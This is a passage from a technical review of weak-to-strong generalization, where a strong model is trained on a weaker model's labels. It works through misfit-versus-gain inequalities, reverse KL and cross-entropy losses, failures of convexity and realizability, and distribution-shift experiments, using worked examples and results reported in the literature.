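In the language experiments, they used GPT-2 as the weak model and GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL as students. The four datasets were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), SciQ (science questions), CosmosQA (commonsense reading comprehension) and Amazon Polarity (whether a product review is positive). They trained the weak model's head on half of the training data with true labels, used it to label the other half, and fitted 100 mixed heads to those labels with reverse KL. Every student had a lower test loss than the weak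 model. On all four datasets, larger students had a larger misfit and a lower test loss.

The results for images were similar. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled pictures for two stronger networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/8. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, test loss fell and accuracy rose as the misfit grew. On ImageNet, the ViT student beat the 64.2% that Burns and colleagues had reported for the same pair of models. Mulgund and Pabbaraju changed both the loss and the number of heads, so it isn't clear which change caused the improvement.

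Accuracy didn't always follow the loss. Among the language datasets, accuracy never fell as student size grew on CosmosQA, Amazon Polarity and SciQ, but it did on BoolQ. A small example shows that accuracy can get worse while the loss improves, even when the theorem holds exactly. Let the target probability of "yes" be 0.45 on two equally likely inputs, and let the weak model give 0.9 and 0.4. The best constant student under reverse KL gives 0.71, and its cross-entropy is 0.17 lower than the weak model's. But "no" is the likelier answer on both inputs. The weak model predicts "no" on one of them and the student on neither, so expected accuracy falls from 50% to 45%.

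Mulgund and Pabbaraju also tested the largest student on each dataset with 1, 10, 50 or 100 heads. As the number of heads k grew, the difference between misfit and gain shrank and then levelled off on every dataset except ImageNet. ImageNet has c = 1,000 classes, so √(c/k) is still above 3 with 100 heads, and they suspect that this hid the trend. On the other datasets, part of the shrinkage may come from a decrease in the misfit itself, since a mixture of more heads can fit the weak labels at least as closely as a mixture of fewer.

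The levelling off indicates that the number of heads was not the only cause of the difference between misfit and gain. On the real datasets, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, so the students improved by less than Corollary 4.2 would guarantee. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute this largely to a failure of realizability. Strong models trained on true labels still had a substantial test loss, so the target was not in the class.

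To test this explanation, they replaced the target with the predictions of the best strong model trained on true labels, and measured both the weak model's error and the student's error against them. The new target is in the student's class by construction. With this change, the gain matched the misfit much more closely across the language datasets and CIFAR-10.

This is good evidence that the missing target caused much of the discrepancy, but the misfit is still not a practical measure of improvement. The new gain measures progress towards the best strong model's predictions, including its mistakes, and computing it requires a model trained on true labels. Someone with only the weak labels would have seen the misfit and overestimated the improvement.

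### Later comparisons of forward and reverse losses

Yao and colleagues also proved a version of the reverse-KL bound for finite samples and imperfect features. If ε is the KL error of the best model in the class, the bound gains a term of order √ε, as it does for squared error. They state that the sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, faster than the fourth-root rate in Charikar and colleagues' theorem. Their proof of that rate has a gap. They infer that one weighted average of log ratios is small because another is, which doesn't follow when some of the log ratios are positive and others negative. Using Pinsker's inequality for that step gives the fourth-root rate again.

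The same group proved bounds that hold for any student, without assuming convexity or realizability. The student's error differs from the weak model's, in either direction, by at most a constant times the square root of the misfit. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends this to the f-divergences, a family of losses that includes KL. The constant can be too large for the bound to be useful. In the February paper on reverse KL, the smaller version of the constant is √2 divided by the lowest probability a model can output, which was 0.001 in the experiments. A misfit of 0.1 would then limit the gain to about 447, but no model in those experiments could have a cross-entropy above 6.9.

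*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* compares forward and reverse losses in reward modelling on two preference datasets, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. With GPT-2 models, reverse KL gave a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12 combinations of dataset, weak model and student. With Pythia models, reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12. Yao and colleagues suggest that Pythia models are better supervisors, which leaves less label noise for reverse KL to filter out. They also warn that reverse KL could amplify a weak model's errors when that model's labels are very noisy.

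They attribute the advantage to reverse KL concentrating on the answers the weak model is confident about, while forward KL makes the student match the whole distribution, including unreliable low probabilities. With only two possible answers, though, there is just one probability to match. The worked example suggests that, on these datasets, reverse KL favours the confident labels when the student can't fit every label. It should therefore help when the weak model's confident labels are its more reliable ones.

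Many of these experiments also use *reverse cross-entropy*, which swaps the arguments of cross-entropy. Training with forward cross-entropy is equivalent to training with forward KL, because the two differ only by the entropy of the fixed weak labels. Reverse cross-entropy, however, equals reverse KL plus the student's own entropy, so minimizing it also pushes the student towards certainty. In the two-input example, it would move the student from 0.75 to 1, or to the upper limit the class allows.

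Yao and colleagues nevertheless state a bound for reverse cross-entropy, with the logarithm of the number of classes added. They call this extra term negligible for two classes, but it is 0.69, which equals the entire cross-entropy loss from guessing 50%. The bound also fails in the example. If the function class contains all constants from 0.01 to 0.99 and the target is 0.5, minimizing reverse cross-entropy selects 0.99, which has a cross-entropy of 2.31. The stated bound would put it below 1.

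The push towards certainty does less harm to accuracy, which depends only on which answer gets the higher probability. It can even help when the weak model is unsure. The paper on the Bregman decomposition tested this by shrinking the labels towards 50% without changing which answer they favoured. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate even when the labels were almost exactly 50%, while those trained with ordinary cross-entropy quickly lost accuracy.

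*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* reports that, on unmodified weak labels, the better loss differed between the same two kinds of preference data. Reverse cross-entropy was more accurate for all six pairs of models on helpfulness, where accuracies were between 66% and 70%. Ordinary cross-entropy was more accurate for five of the six on harmlessness, where accuracies were between 93% and 97%. Losses that combined the two had or tied for the best result in all 12 cases. Yao, Xu and colleagues likewise found that Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the forward and reverse KL, consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy, as did reverse KL alone. When they corrupted 10% to 40% of the weak labels, another f-divergence, the Hellinger distance, performed best, although it has no guarantee that the gain is at least the misfit.

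## What happens when the strong class is not convex or lacks the target

The misfit inequality requires the student's class to be convex and to contain the target. If the class is not convex, training can produce a student worse than the weak model even when the class contains the target. If the class lacks the target, the student may lose something the weak model had right. In both cases the student still disagrees with the weak model, but we can't tell from the amount of disagreement that the student got worse.

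### Classes with gaps

In the two-input example, the target is 1 on both inputs and the weak model outputs 3 and 1. Suppose the student can learn only two functions, the target itself and a function that outputs 4 and 1. The target's average squared distance from the weak labels is (4 + 0)/2 = 2, and the other function's is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, so training picks the other function. The student's error is then (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5, while the weak model's is 2. The misfit is 0.5, so if the inequality held, the student's error would be at least 0.5 lower than the weak model's, but it is 2.5 higher.

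The small-step argument fails because the class has nothing between its two members. A tenth of the way from (4, 1) to the target is (3.7, 1), which is closer to the weak labels. In a convex class, training could have moved through that point to (3, 1), where the student copies the weak model exactly and the misfit and gain are both zero. Here the student is stuck at (4, 1), on the opposite side of the weak model from the target. The cross term is −1.5, so the gain, which equals the misfit plus twice the cross term, is −2.5.

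If the class contains the target, the student's error is at most four times the weak model's. Training never picks a function farther from the weak labels than the target is, so by the triangle inequality the student's root-mean-square distance from the target is at most twice the weak model's. Squaring gives the factor of four. The example can come close to this limit. If the second function answers 4.9 and 1, training still picks it over the target, and the student's error is 7.6 against a maximum of 8.

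An ordinary classifier can fail in the same way as the artificial two-function class. Suppose a logistic head's log-odds are one adjustable weight times a single feature, which equals 1 on one input and 3 on the other. The target probability is 50% on both inputs, which the head can express with a weight of zero. The weak model gives 85% on both. Under reverse KL, the loss for which Mulgund and Pabbaraju proved their inequality, the best weight is about 0.9, and the student gives 71% and 94%. Its KL error is 0.410, compared with 0.337 for the weak model, even though the misfit is 0.050.

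This head's log-odds on the second input are always three times those on the first, so it can't match two equal labels. Its closest approximation is too low on the first input, at 71%, and too high on the second, at 94%. The overconfident 94% adds more error than the 71% removes. The mixtures of heads that Mulgund and Pabbaraju use can make predictions that a single head can't. A mixture with 85% of its weight on a head that is almost certain of "yes" and 15% on one almost certain of "no" would nearly copy the weak model, with almost no misfit and no gain.

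The gain can still roughly match the misfit when the strong class is not convex, as it did when Charikar and colleagues put a nonlinear function after the student's last layer. A network whose weights can all change during fine-tuning also generally has a nonconvex class, but we can't tell from its misfit alone whether it behaves like those experiments or like the logistic head above.

### A target the student cannot express

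The other assumption, that the class contains the target, can fail even when the class is convex. In the two-input example, the misfit was 1 but the gain was 1, 0 or −1, depending on the target. The student in that example could only output constants, so it was arguably too limited to learn a target of 3 and 1. *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives a case where this objection doesn't apply, because the student would beat the weak model if it had correct labels.

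Each input consists of three fair coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The weak model computes 2u + z + v. The student can learn any linear function of u and z but has no access to v. Because v is independent of the other two flips, the student's best fit to the weak labels is 2u + z.

Each flip squares to 1 and the product of two different flips averages zero, so the average square of any linear combination of flips is the sum of its squared coefficients. The misfit, for instance, is the average of v², which is 1. The table gives the errors for two possible targets.

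| | Target ½u + v | Target −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Weak error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |
| Student error with correct labels | 1 | 1 |

Dropping the v term makes the student less accurate when the target is ½u + v, because the weak model's coefficient of v is exactly right, but more accurate when the target is −½u − v, because that coefficient then has the wrong sign.

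The table follows the rule given earlier for students that minimize squared error over a linear subspace. We can derive the rule by splitting every function into a part the student can express and a remainder it can't. The product of any expressible part and any remainder averages to zero. The weak model's error on each input is e = w − g, with parts e_in and e_out, and the target g has parts g_in and g_out.

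The weak label is g + e, so the student, which keeps only the expressible part, computes g_in + e_in. Subtracting the target gives

s − g = e_in − g_out

while the weak model's distance from the target is

w − g = e_in + e_out

Squaring and averaging removes the products, leaving

student error = E[e_in²] + E[g_out²]

weak error = E[e_in²] + E[e_out²]

and therefore

gain = E[e_out²] − E[g_out²]

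The student's error includes all of e_in, so e_in cancels out of the gain. This leaves a gain equal to the squared size of the weak error that the student removes, minus the squared size of the part of the target that the student can't represent. With the target ½u + v, the weak model makes no error along v, so the gain is 0 − 1 = −1. With the target −½u − v, the weak model's error includes 2v, so the gain is 4 − 1 = 3.

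Since the filtered error can't be negative, this kind of student never loses more than E[g_out²], which is also its error after training on correct labels. A student with good pretrained features can therefore lose only a little. The logistic head has no such guarantee, and it lost accuracy even though it could have matched its target exactly.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the sign

The misfit measures the part of the weak model's answers that the student drops, w_out. This is the sum of g_out and e_out, so it mixes correct information with error. Substituting it into the identity gives

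gain = misfit − 2E[g(w − s)]

The last term compares the target with what the student dropped. If the two tend to have the same sign, the student dropped something useful. The last term is an average that requires the target, while everything else in the equation comes from the two models' outputs. A sample of correct labels would provide an estimate of this average.

No amount of unlabelled data can replace those labels. In the coin example, the inputs, the weak labels and the student are identical under both targets, and training thousands more students on the weak labels would not help a developer tell the targets apart. Any rule for guessing whether the student improved must therefore give the same answer under both targets, or choose at random with the same odds. *Accuracy Is Not Value* concludes that every such rule is wrong at least half the time under one of the two targets.

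This impossibility holds even with ordinary targets and a capable student. Both targets stay between −1.5 and 1.5, and under either one a student trained on correct labels would have a much lower error than the weak model. The impossibility arises because the developer doesn't know whether the student's class contains the target. If it does, g_out is zero and the gain equals the misfit, so the impossibility no longer applies.

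A weaker assumption can still guarantee improvement. Suppose the developer knows only that the inexpressible part of the target has an average square of at most A. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain lies between misfit − 2√(A × misfit) and misfit + 2√(A × misfit), so improvement is certain only when the misfit exceeds 4A. In the coin example, A and the misfit are both 1, so the bounds are −1 and 3, and the two targets reach them.

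For linear students, this condition is much easier to meet than the one in Charikar and colleagues' general theorem. With a weak error of 1 and an A of 0.01, a misfit above 0.04 guarantees an improvement, whereas their bound requires 0.36. But the developer still has to justify the value of A, and the disagreement between the models provides no evidence for it.

Knowing the weak model's accuracy wouldn't tell us whether the student will improve on it either. Suppose the weak error is 5 and A is 2. If the student filters out 4 units of the error and inherits 1, its error is 3. If it filters out 1 and inherits 4, its error is 6. In the paper's simulated groups of weak models, the rank correlation between a weak model's accuracy and its value as a teacher was 0.70 when errors pointed in random directions, but only 0.34 when they had more structure. All the paper's experiments are synthetic,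 so we don't yet know how often real students lose accuracy in this way.

The most accurate student can have zero misfit. Suppose a second weak model computes −2u + z − v. A student trained on its labels has a misfit of 1, like the original student, but with the two gains reversed. If the developer averages the two models' labels, u and v cancel and only z remains, which the student can copy exactly. This student's misfit and gain are both zero, but its error is 2.25 under either target, lower than that of a student trained on either model alone.

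### Averaging over training runs

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* assumes neither convexity nor realizability. It treats the weak model as random, because training on another sample of data or from another initialization would have produced a different model. The student is random too, since it learns from the weak model's labels. All errors and misfits are therefore averages over repeated runs of the whole procedure as well as over inputs.

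If we repeat the procedure many times and keep only the runs that end with a particular student, those runs may have used different weak models. The paper calls their average prediction on each input the student's *posterior mean teacher*, which we write as m.

For squared error, the derivation starts from the identity that holds for any three functions:

gain = misfit + 2E[(g − s)(s − w)]

Among the runs that end with the same student, g and s don't change, so averaging affects only w and replaces it with m:

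gain = misfit + 2E[(g − s)(s − m)]

If the student equals its posterior mean teacher, the last term is zero and the average gain equals the average misfit. Otherwise, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of the term, which gives the squared-error case of the paper's Theorem 4.1:

student error ≤ weak error − misfit + 2√(student error × E[(s − m)²])

The last term is the *residual*. For other Bregman losses, the theorem has the same form, with the target first in the error and the student first in the misfit, as in Mulgund and Pabbaraju's version. The residual then compares ψ′(s) with the average of ψ′(w), which for KL means comparing log-odds. A companion inequality swaps the arguments throughout. It fits ordinary training, but its error puts the target second, a drawback it shares with the swapped bound for a single logistic head.

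A small change to the two-input example shows how the averaging works. Suppose training produces a weak model that answers (3, 1) in half of all runs and (1, 3) in the other half. The student must give both inputs the same answer, so it answers 2 every time. Because the student's answers are the same whichever weak model taught it, its posterior mean teacher is the plain average of the two, (2, 2), which matches the student's own answers. Now let the target be (3, 1), which the student can't express.

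| Weak model | Weak error | Student error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average gain equals the misfit, as the theorem requires, even though the target is outside the class. The average gain in this example would be 1 for any target, because the student has removed the random variation between weak models, which lowers the average squared error by the amount of that variation.

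But in any single run the student either loses 1 or gains 3, the same two outcomes as in the coin example. The theorem is therefore consistent with the impossibility result. It gives the gain averaged over the weak models that might have been trained, while a developer usually has one weak model and wants to know whether the student improved on it.

The theorem also helps little when every run produces the same weak model. The posterior mean teacher is then the weak model itself, and E[(s − m)²] is the misfit. In the example with the two-function class, the residual is 2√(4.5 × 0.5) = 3, and the bound on the student's error is 2 − 0.5 + 3 = 4.5. The bound equals the student's actual error, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

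The same weakness affects errors that the student does filter out. With a target of (1, 1), a weak model that always answers (3, 1) and a student that answers 2, the original theorem guarantees a gain of 1. The averaged theorem only bounds the student's error by 3, which is higher than the weak error of 2. This theorem works well for mistakes that vary from run to run, but not for a bias that every weak model shares, such as a consistent preference for answers with citations.

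Disagreement between runs also doesn't guarantee a gain. If we train two weak models independently in the example above and call one of them the student, they agree half the time and otherwise differ by 2 on both inputs, so the average misfit is 2. Neither is better on average, so the average gain is zero. This student has its own random errors, whereas the student that answers 2 gives the average of its possible teachers' answers.

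### A student that cannot learn all the noise

The condition that the student equals its posterior mean teacher does not explain why training would produce such a student. The paper explains this for one case, a large student trained by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

The weak model is a linear function of d input numbers. Each of its weights is the sum of a fixed value and random noise with variance B. The student passes the inputs through a fixed random layer, which is far wider than d, and fits a final linear layer to n weak labels. The number of labels is a fraction γ of d, with γ below 1, so there are too few labels to determine all the weak model's weights. As all the dimensions grow, Theorem 5.1 shows that

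misfit → B(1 − γ)

and Corollary 5.2 shows that the residual goes to zero. The gain therefore approaches B(1 − γ) too. With B = 1 and labels for a quarter of the dimensions, it is 0.75.

A very large student can use the n labels to learn the weak model's weights almost perfectly in n directions. It has no information about the remaining directions, so the ridge penalty keeps its weights there near zero. The weak model's weights in those directions are random noise averaging about zero, so its posterior mean teacher would also predict zero. The student improves because it hasn't seen enough labels to learn all of the noise. More weak labels shrink the gain, which falls to 0.1 at γ = 0.9.

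Under these assumptions, the squares of the fixed parts of the weak model's weights have a bounded sum, while the total noise grows in proportion to d. In the limit, almost everything the weak model predicts is noise. If the target stays bounded, a student that ignored the labels and always answered zero would have a misfit and a gain of B, which is more than the trained student gains. The example proves that the residual can vanish, but it is a poor model of a weak supervisor whose labels contain useful information.

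The paper also doesn't address nonconvex classes, since a linear layer on fixed features gives a convex class. It conjectures a similar result for cross-entropy but doesn't prove one. Its conclusion about student size is also limited. Making the student larger drives the residual to zero but also reduces the misfit towards its minimum of B(1 − γ), so a larger student may be more certain to improve but improve by less.

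### Experiments with several teachers and combined losses

The experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* cover nonconvex classes, because they fine-tune all the weights of GPT-2 and Qwen language models. The posterior mean teacher of such a model cannot be computed directly, so the paper instead trains several copies of the weak model on separate subsets of the data, averages their log-probabilities and uses the combined predictions as labels.

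On Amazon Polarity, the team used five subsets of 10,000 reviews, half of each for the weak model and half for the student. Students of the combined teacher had a lower test loss than students of individual teachers, mostly because their predictions varied less between runs. The difference was smaller for larger students, which the team interprets as a sign that they were already closer to their posterior mean teachers. Larger students did not always do better, since with a Qwen-1.8B teacher, the student with 14 billion parameters had a higher loss than the one with 7 billion.

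These results are good evidence for averaging several teachers, but weaker evidence for the theorem. The average of all the teachers is not the average of those that could have produced a particular student, and the team didn't measure the residual. Most of the students' loss also came from bias, the error that remains after averaging over runs, and averaging teachers doesn't remove the bias they share.

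The paper also uses its theorem to motivate training with both cross-entropy and reverse cross-entropy. When the bound is written in terms of these losses, more confident student predictions lower it if everything else stays the same. But the residual may not stay the same, because it contains the student's error, which grows if the student becomes confidently wrong.

The team tried two ways of combining reverse and ordinary cross-entropy. One uses reverse cross-entropy for the 5% to 30% of labels the weak model is least confident about, and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. The other, which earlier researchers designed for noisy labels, adds the two losses with fixed weights.

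On the two preference datasets, where the combined losses did best, the margins were mostly small. On harmlessness, the better combination beat ordinary cross-entropy by less than one percentage point for all six pairs of models. On helpfulness, the advantage was about three points for the two pairs with a Qwen-14B student and under one point for the other four. Each test set had 4,000 examples, so an accuracy near 68% has a sampling error of about 0.7 points. The results for the combinations are also the best of four or five settings, whereas ordinary cross-entropy had no settings to choose from.

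On ImageNet, with AlexNet as the teacher, the choice of loss mattered more. A ViT-B/8 student reached 66.7% with ordinary cross-entropy, 54.6% with reverse cross-entropy alone and 70.0% with the combination that switches between them. A ResNet-50 student reached 61.7% with ordinary cross-entropy and with both combinations, but only 44.7% with reverse cross-entropy alone. Switching losses may therefore be useful for training, but its success doesn't show that the residual was small or that the misfit measured the improvement.

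### The unknown residual and the independent test input

Using the theorem to predict an improvement runs into a circularity. The residual contains the student's error against the target, which is the quantity the theorem is supposed to bound. For squared error, this can be solved with some algebra. Let δ be E[(s − m)²], the student's average squared distance from its posterior mean teacher. Then

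√(student error) ≤ √δ + √(weak error − misfit + δ)

The second square root is the posterior mean teacher's root-mean-square error, so the inequality means that a student close to a good averaged teacher is also good. With a weak error of 1, a misfit of 0.5 and a δ of 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.66. If δ is 0.1, the limit rises to 1.19 and the bound no longer guarantees improvement. The limit equals the weak error when δ is 0.0625, an eighth of the misfit.

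This removes the student's error from the right-hand side but leaves two other unknowns, the weak model's error and δ. Measuring the weak model's error requires correct labels. Estimating δ would require repeating the training procedure many times, including training new weak models on new samples of correctly labelled data. A developer with one weak model and one student can measure only the misfit between them, which is one sample of the quantity that the theorem averages.

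The theorem also assumes that the test input is independent of both models. The derivation replaced w with m by averaging over the weak models that could have produced the student. That replacement is not valid if the weak model's scores determine the student's test input, because the input then carries information about the weak model.

For example, let the weak model again answer (3, 1) or (1, 3) with equal probability, let the student answer 2, and let the target be 3 on both inputs. On an input drawn at random, the weak model is right half the time and has an average error of 2, while the student's error is 1. The gain is 1, the same as the misfit. Now suppose that in each run we choose the input that the weak model scores higher. The weak model answers 3 there, which is correct, and the student still answers 2. The misfit is still 1, but the gain is −1.

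## Why the inequality is tied to the training inputs

In that last example, the weak model's scores determined which input to test. The inequality can also fail without any selection by score, if inputs occur in different proportions than they did in training. Proportions change this way when people train a classifier on one hospital's scans and use it at another. The theorems of Charikar and colleagues and of Mulgund and Pabbaraju take every average over a single distribution, the one that supplied the student's training inputs.

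### The identity under a new distribution

Let Q be any distribution of inputs, and write E_Q[...] for an average over it. The identity behind the squared-error proof is algebra that holds on each input separately, so it also holds for averages over Q:

gain under Q = misfit under Q + 2E_Q[(g − s)(s − w)]

The sign of the last term is not guaranteed under Q. The small-step argument holds only if no step towards the target brings the student closer to the weak labels. Training ensures this only on average over the training inputs, so the same step may well bring the student closer to the weak labels under Q.

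In the two-input example, the target is 1 on both inputs, the weak model outputs 3 and 1, and the student, fitted with equal weights, outputs 2 on both. Let the first input occur with probability q. The student differs from the weak model by 1 on both inputs, so the misfit is 1 for every q. The student's error is also 1 for every q, while the weak model's error is 4q, so the gain is 4q − 1.

| Weight on first input (q) | Weak error | Student error | Misfit | Cross term | Gain |
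|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 (as in training) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The gain runs from −1 to 3, the same range as in the coin-flip example. The student's class contains the target here, unlike in that example, and only the proportions of the inputs change.

Knowing that the class contains the target is also no longer enough to determine the gain. Suppose a developer knows that the target is some constant c, but not which one. When the inputs are weighted equally, the gain is 1 for every c. If only the second input occurs, the gain is 2c − 3, which is negative when c = 1 and positive when c = 2.

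Retraining on the new proportions restores the guarantee. A student fitted with weight q on the first input answers 1 + 2q, and its gain and misfit are both 4q(1 − q). At q = 0.1, the refitted student answers 1.2 and gains 0.36, while the original student loses 0.6. A developer can refit the student without correct labels, using only inputs from the new distribution and the weak model's answers to them.

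*Accuracy Is Not Value* shows that a linear learning rule must be an orthogonal projection if the student's error is to equal the weak error it inherits plus the error it would make with correct labels, for every target and every weak model. "Orthogonal" means that the product of what the student keeps and what it drops averages to zero over the inputs, so whether a rule is orthogonal depends on the input distribution.

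In the example, the student keeps the (1, 1) part of the weak model's errors and drops the (1, −1) part. The product of these parts is 1 on the first input and −1 on the second, so it averages to zero only when the inputs are equally common. The weak model is right on the second input because the two parts cancel there. The student has only the (1, 1) part, so it gets that input wrong.

### Harmless shifts and harmful ones

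The guarantee still holds under some changes in the input distribution. Let r be the ratio of an input's probability under Q to its probability in training. The cross term under Q is then the training average of r(g − s)(s − w). If the student's class is a linear subspace, the training average of s − w times any function in the class is zero. The cross term therefore stays at zero whenever r(g − s) is in the class, which means the student could represent g − s after it is reweighted by r.

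In the four-answer example, the student gives one score to all correct answers and another to all wrong ones. Suppose wrong answers rise from half of the inputs to 90%, while the two wrong answers remain equally common, as do the two correct ones. The gain and the misfit then both become 14.5.

Suppose instead that answer D, the one with the made-up citation, stops occurring and the other three are equally common. The misfit is 6, but the student's error is 7.3 higher than the weak model's. The student had scored C, the brief wrong answer, at 5 only because the weak model gave D a 9. Without D, the student still overrates C, which the weak model scored nearly right, and no longer gains from correcting the weak model's error on D.

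Rare inputs cause a further problem because real training only approximates the best fit. A student can be far from that fit on an input that occurs once in a million examples and still have almost the lowest possible misfit. In their proof, Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore multiply the permitted shortfall by the probability of the rarest input. If that input becomes common after training, the student's behaviour on it matters even though training has hardly constrained it.

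### Changing the mix of groups

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) derives the squared-error gain for data with a majority and a minority group. In its example, most cows appear in pastures and most camels in deserts, and the minority group is animals against an unusual background. The minority's share can differ among the labelled data that trained the weak model, the inputs the student learns from, and the test set. Both models can express the target, but the weak model makes errors because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels.

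Their formulas give a nonnegative gain when the student has plenty of weak labels and the test set has the same minority share as the student's inputs. This result holds for any minority share in the weak model's training data and is consistent with the misfit inequality.

The result changes when the test share differs. In the simplest version, the two models' features for telling the groups apart have nothing in common. Let ℓ, u and t be the minority shares in the weak model's data, the student's inputs and the test set. Up to a common factor, the errors are

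weak error = p + m(t − ℓ)²

student error = 1 + m(u − ℓ)²

where p is one more than the number of group features in the weak model and m measures how well separated the groups are. Take p = 2, m = 20, ℓ = 0.4 and u = 0.1. The student's error is 2.8 for every test set. On a test set with a minority share of 0.1, the weak model's error is 3.8 and the gain is 1. At a share of 0.5, the weak error is only 2.2 and the gain is −0.6. The gain is lowest at 0.4, because the weak model is most accurate on the mix it was trained on.

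In this version, if the student's inputs have the same minority share as the weak model's data, the gain stays positive for every t, even when the test set changes. But this result assumes that the weak model's errors come from random label noise, and the gain is an average over repeated training runs.

Liu and colleagues also trained the final layers of pretrained image models on four benchmarks, including one in which birds appear against land or water. When the weak model had learned from the original data, which had a minority share of 5% or less, students with equally imbalanced inputs gained accuracy on average on all four. The gain shrank as the student's inputs became more balanced, even though this brought them closer to the balanced test set. This is compatible with the inequality, which gives a minimum gain and doesn't imply that matching the test set maximizes the gain.

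### A weak model on unfamiliar data

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, studied weak models that label data unlike their own training data. Their weak model was AlexNet, trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It labelled images from ImageNet-C, which has 19 kinds of corruption such as blur, noise and fog. The student, a stronger image network, trained on those labels, and they tested both models on other images with the same corruption.

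On clean images, the student recovered 74% of the gap between AlexNet and the same strong network trained on correct labels. On corrupted images, it was less accurate than AlexNet for 11 of the 19 corruptions, averaged over two versions of the experiment. It was less accurate for 6 corruptions with the original AlexNet and for 14 after the team retrained AlexNet's last layer. Many of the losses were small. One of the largest was on images with glass blur, where the retrained AlexNet's accuracy was 9.6%, the student's was 7.8%, and that of the strong network trained on correct labels was 31.8%.

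The results on naturally occurring shifts were less severe but still poor.

| Data | Weak model | Student | Strong model with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs from new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue slides from a different hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images from a different period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

A changed Q cannot explain these failures, because Jeon and colleagues tested each student on the same distribution it had learned from, and the theorem puts no condition on the weak model's training data. The strong network's low accuracy with correct labels suggests that its class often lacked the target. The experiments also measured accuracy, which can fall even when the loss improves.

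The study shows that a developer should not expect much from a weak model's labels on data it handles poorly. As a remedy, the study proposes training several weak models and learning how much weight to give each. With three weak models, average accuracy on the three natural shifts rose from 46.8% to 52.0%, still far below the 84.1% that the strong network averaged with correct labels.

### Reward models on other preference data

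*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tests models on inputs that differ from their training inputs. It uses three preference datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, the team trained a small reward model on correct labels and a larger one on the small model's labels. They then tested both on that dataset and, without further training, on the other two in the same category. They used a pair of Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and a similar pair of Qwen models.

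The Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, one of the helpfulness datasets, gave these accuracies:

| Test dataset | Weak model | Student | Large model with correct HelpSteer3 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 63.9% | 68.7% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.0% |

On Anthropic Helpful, the student scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The paper presents results like this as hidden failures, which is worrying for anyone planning to use the student there. But the student did not fail in terms of prediction gain, because the weak model's accuracy dropped just as far.

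The same holds across the whole study. The plain student beat its weak model in 22 of the 24 tests on datasets it wasn't trained on, tied in one and lost one by 0.04 percentage points. On their training datasets, students beat their weak models in only 9 of 12 comparisons. The average gain, calculated from the paper's figures, was 1.2 points on the training datasets and 2.4 points on the others.

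Most of the accuracy lost on other datasets would have been lost with correct labels too. Students trained on weak labels scored 6.4 points lower than a large model trained on correct labels from the test dataset. A large model trained on correct labels from the original dataset also fell short of that model, by 5.2 points. The weak labels therefore accounted for about 1.2 points, close to the 1.0 point they accounted for on the original dataset.

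The paper suggests that fine-tuning on weak labels pulls the strong model's internal representations towards features that are useful only on the training dataset. The team compared the fine-tuned Llama models with the original and found that the representations had changed most in the middle and final layers. They added a penalty, ANCHOR, on the distance between the strong model's final-layer representations and those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. The penalty raised the HelpSteer3-trained model's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54% to 61%.

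They also froze both students' representations and trained a linear classifier on each, using correct HelpSteer3 labels. On Anthropic Helpful, the classifier reached 55% with the plain student's representations and 60% with ANCHOR's. This suggests that the plain student learned a poor final score and that its representations also became less useful. Charikar and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this second problem, because it assumes that fine-tuning leaves the representations fixed.

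Drift is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The strongest penalty kept the representations closest to the originals but gave lower accuracy than a weaker penalty. With the Qwen models, ANCHOR worsened transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, leaving the student 2.6 points below its weak model. The paper says it does not establish drift as the only cause.

The datasets also differ in many ways at once. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, and preferred responses average 389 and 56 tokens. The labels in Anthropic Helpful come from human comparisons, while those in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4 ratings. The target may therefore change along with the inputs, but the identity for Q assumes a fixed target. The study measured accuracy rather than misfit, so we can't use it to check how well misfit tracked the gain on the new datasets.

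### Choosing training inputs for reliable labels

Training on a different distribution from the test set can also help. In the two-input example, if the student trains only on the second input, where the weak model is right, it answers 1 everywhere and makes no errors. On an even mix of the two inputs, its gain and misfit are both 2. If it trains only on the first input, it answers 3 everywhere, and its misfit on the even mix is again 2, but its gain is −2.

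Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, put this idea into practice by training a small network on a labelled dataset of multiple-choice questions to predict, from the weak model's internal activations, whether the model's answer was correct. They then applied the network to other multiple-choice datasets and trained students only on the answers it rated most reliable.

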